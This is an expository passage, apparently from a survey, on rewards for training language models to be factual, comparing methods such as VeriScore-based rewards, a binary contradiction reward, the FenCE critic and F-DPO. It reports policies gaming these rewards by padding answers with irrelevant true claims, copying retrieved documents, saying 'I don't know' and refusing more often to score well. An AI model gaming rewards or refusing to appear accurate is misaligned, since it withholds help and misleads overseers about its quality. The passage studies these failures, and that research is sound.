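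Precision alone is also a poor reward because, like an average of p(True) scores, it discourages detail. Suppose one answer makes 10 claims, all true, and another makes 20, of which 18 are true. The longer answer contains eight more true claims, but its precision is 0.90 and the shorter one's is 1.00. GRPO would make the shorter answer more likely, and DPO would treat it as the preferred answer.

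Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore designed a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the total number of claims. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The second term rewards detail, though each extra claim adds less than the one before. The third term adds $\mu$ if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and equal relevance, the longer answer in the example scores slightly higher, 1.152 compared with 1.149.

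The reward includes a relevance term because true claims can be irrelevant to the question. When asked in an early run who Leon Wildes was, the policy replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Llama 3.3 70B extracted the claims and checked them against Google results. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged relevance, so part of the reward came from a frozen copy of the policy's starting model. GPT-4o, a closed model, was used only after training, to compare answers. The table shows averages over six tests.

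| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The paper's main model was trained on the precision and relevance rewards without the detail term, yet it made 23% more supported claims than the original model. Even training on precision alone increased detail, probably because the 1 in the denominator gives a single true claim a score of only 0.5, while 20 true claims score 0.95.

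Without the relevance term, the policy raised its score by adding true statements that were less relevant to the question. DPO had a similar problem. Answers from a model trained on pairs ranked by VeriScore reached 67.8% precision, but GPT-4o preferred them only 37.8% of the time.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the method with a tenth of the original training in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. The training was too short to refute the original result, but 36% of the biographies their model wrote contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt, so the reward still allowed filler.

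### Failing an answer for one contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler reward. Qwen3-32B reads the whole answer alongside passages from up to ten saved web pages and looks for contradictions. The answer earns 1 if Qwen3-32B finds none and 0 if it finds any. With this reward, the share of wrong claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, compared with 40.6% for a reward based on VeriScore.

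The binary reward also reduced general helpfulness less than VeriScore did. The policy's AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 53.9, compared with 42.2 after training on VeriScore. This may be partly because the researchers stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

An all-or-nothing reward can still encourage short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims is free of errors 36% of the time, compared with 77% for an answer with five. The penalty for drifting from the original policy counteracts this incentive. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty too low, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this.

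"I don't know" doesn't contradict the retrieved evidence, so it earns the full reward. On PopQA, a test of short factual questions, the trained policy declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was about the same as before training (20.6% against 20.2%), so it hadn't forgotten the facts.

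Checking only for contradictions avoids penalizing true claims that no source mentions, such as Ana Reyes's job in Burgos. It also misses any false claim that the saved pages don't contradict, so every answer passes if the search finds nothing relevant.

### A critic built from the policy's own base

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed earlier, in *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, that a small open model could do the checking. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-chat on claims that people had already compared with documents. Their critic, FenCE, reads results from Bing, Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, then writes an explanation and a verdict.

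On a benchmark of human verdicts, FenCE scored 74.7% in balanced accuracy, which weights supported and unsupported claims equally. The same model scored 66.4% before this training, and GPT-4 scored 75.3%.

The researchers then used FenCE to train a policy that also started from Llama3-8B-chat. When FenCE rejected a claim, they asked the policy whether the claim was true, without showing it any documents. If the policy answered "unknown", it removed the claim. Otherwise, it corrected the claim using FenCE's explanation. This kept unfamiliar facts out of the training data. FenCE scored the original and revised answers, and the researchers used DPO to train the policy to prefer the higher-scoring ones.

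Xie and colleagues also tested Zhang and colleagues' tuned self-judge, which scores claims from memory. It raised the share of correct claims from 51.0% to 56.8%. Ranking unrevised answers with FenCE and its documents raised the share to 60.9%, or 65.4% when the revisions were added. The advantage over the self-judge is promising, but the test had only 100 biographies and used the same search tools as the training, so an error in what those tools returned could have affected both training and testing.

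The next table compares the average number of claims per answer before and after training. The tests and checkers differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Policy and test | Correct or supported claims | Wrong or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and relevance | Llama 3.1 8B, six tests | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 |
| Binary reward | Qwen3-8B, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |
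| FenCE with revisions | Llama 3 8B, biographies | 17.8 → 20.4 | 17.2 → 10.8 |

All three methods removed many errors without losing much correct detail.

### Facts that training leaves out

Other experiments did find a loss of detail. Li and colleagues trained a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-14B with FActScore as the reward. On LongWiki, a test of long answers, precision rose from 53.2% to 64.7%, but recall fell from 0.503 to 0.472. Recall here is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32, capped at 1, because nobody can list every fact that belongs in an answer.

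The researchers' own dual-fact method, which combines a checklist of facts with a small truthfulness model, raised precision to 59.7% and recall to 0.663. The checking against Wikipedia happens before policy training, so the truthfulness model receives no documents during that training.

In a second set of experiments, Li and colleagues started from the base model and changed the parts of the reward.

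| Reward | Precision on LongWiki | Recall on LongWiki |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.5% | 0.661 |
| p(True), from memory | 56.7% | 0.498 |
| Truthfulness model only | 72.4% | 0.369 |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 0.678 |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 55.2% | 0.681 |

The truthfulness model alone made the policy much more accurate but also made it omit many correct claims. The checklist alone preserved detail without improving accuracy. The combination was almost as precise as p(True), with much higher recall. However, the checklist can reward only facts that appeared in the base model's eight sampled answers, even if the policy could produce other correct ones.

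*Eat Your Precision* (2026) adds a precision term to a checklist reward that measured only coverage, because policies were exploiting it. The new term requires each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary, which also discourages true but irrelevant filler.

### Closed models in the labels and the results

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) introduced calibration-aware generation, which uses fact-checks to prepare training examples instead of rewards. VeriScore checks each step of a model's reasoning against web search results and labels it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything based on unreliable steps. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to label its own reasoning and leave doubtful material out of its answers.

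In a sample of 1,000 training answers, the rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%. After training, Llama 3.1 8B's score on five tests, which combines precision and recall, rose from 61.5 to 71.8, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 65.6 to 69.1. Answers from three Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter. The combined score doesn't show how much correct detail they lost, because supported claims beyond the recall target don't count toward it.

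In the same study, VeriScore and binary rewards barely changed Qwen3-8B's score, although both raised Llama 3.1 8B's to about 68. The binary reward had worked much better on Qwen3-8B in the paper that introduced it, but that paper used different training prompts, a different judge and a different scoring method.

GPT-5 wrote the target answers and was also the model inside VeriScore for the final evaluation, so it might favor a policy that had learned its style. Checking each claim against search results is less open to that bias than giving an overall rating.

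F-DPO, from January 2026, depends more heavily on a closed judge and uses no retrieved evidence. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, had GPT-4o-mini label each answer in a set of preference pairs as factual or not. If the losing answer was factual and the winner wasn't, they swapped the two. They also changed the DPO loss to

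$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here $m$ measures how far training has moved the policy towards the winner and away from the loser. $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the winner is factual and 0 if the two have the same label. Subtracting $\lambda$ makes training push harder on pairs where only the winner is factual.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the labels for F-DPO and scored its results. Chaduvula and colleagues describe the method as needing no outside verifier during training, which is true once the labels exist. By GPT-4o-mini's scores, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers with serious factual problems fell from 42.4% to 8.4%.

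Some of that improvement may reflect how GPT-4o-mini scores refusals. In one example, it gave a factuality score of 9 out of 10 to an answer that refused to help break an agency's encryption, and 1 out of 10 to an answer that complied, on the grounds that it was illegal and unethical. A policy could therefore appear more factual by refusing more often. On AlpacaEval's prompts, Qwen3-8B's error rate, as measured by the same judge, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

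Other evidence suggests that part of the gain was real. GPT-4o mini's scores correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy also rose from 50.0% to 58.5% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which are scored with an answer key and don't depend on the judge. The original scoring will be hard to repeat once OpenAI retires GPT-4o mini.

### What checking costs

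The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by running many steps in parallel, but they used 32 H100 GPUs for the checking alone. Li and colleagues measured about 33 searches per answer for VeriScore, so a GRPO group of 64 answers would need about 2,100 searches.

Preparing the evidence in advance makes scoring faster. After 20 hours of preparation, the dual-fact reward took 2.0 seconds per answer and needed no searches, while VeriScore took 10.9 seconds. The binary reward is two to four times as fast as VeriScore because the judge reads the whole answer at once. But the binary reward's saved pages come from searches based on an existing answer to the prompt, so they may not cover new claims that the policy makes.

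Amatya and colleagues applied five factuality training methods to the same Llama model and found almost no significant improvement over the original model. Changing the source of evidence, the judge or the recall target moved the scores more than any training method did. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for the methods that produced long answers.

A policy that sees the same documents the reward checks against can also exploit the reward by copying from them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as reward hacking, because copied sentences easily pass the check but can make an answer less useful.

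The judge can also make mistakes when the evidence is good, and these errors add up over a long answer. A judge with FenCE's balanced accuracy might accept 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones. On average, it would then accept 14 claims from a 20-claim biography with 18 true claims, and 13 from one with 16.

Further training doesn't always make a judge more reliable overall. In *SEVA* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter fact-checking model gained 15 points on the HaluEval benchmark after four rounds of self-improvement, but lost 10 to 14 points on TruthfulQA. A team that retrains its judge alongside the policy would need to test the judge on several kinds of claims to catch a loss like this.
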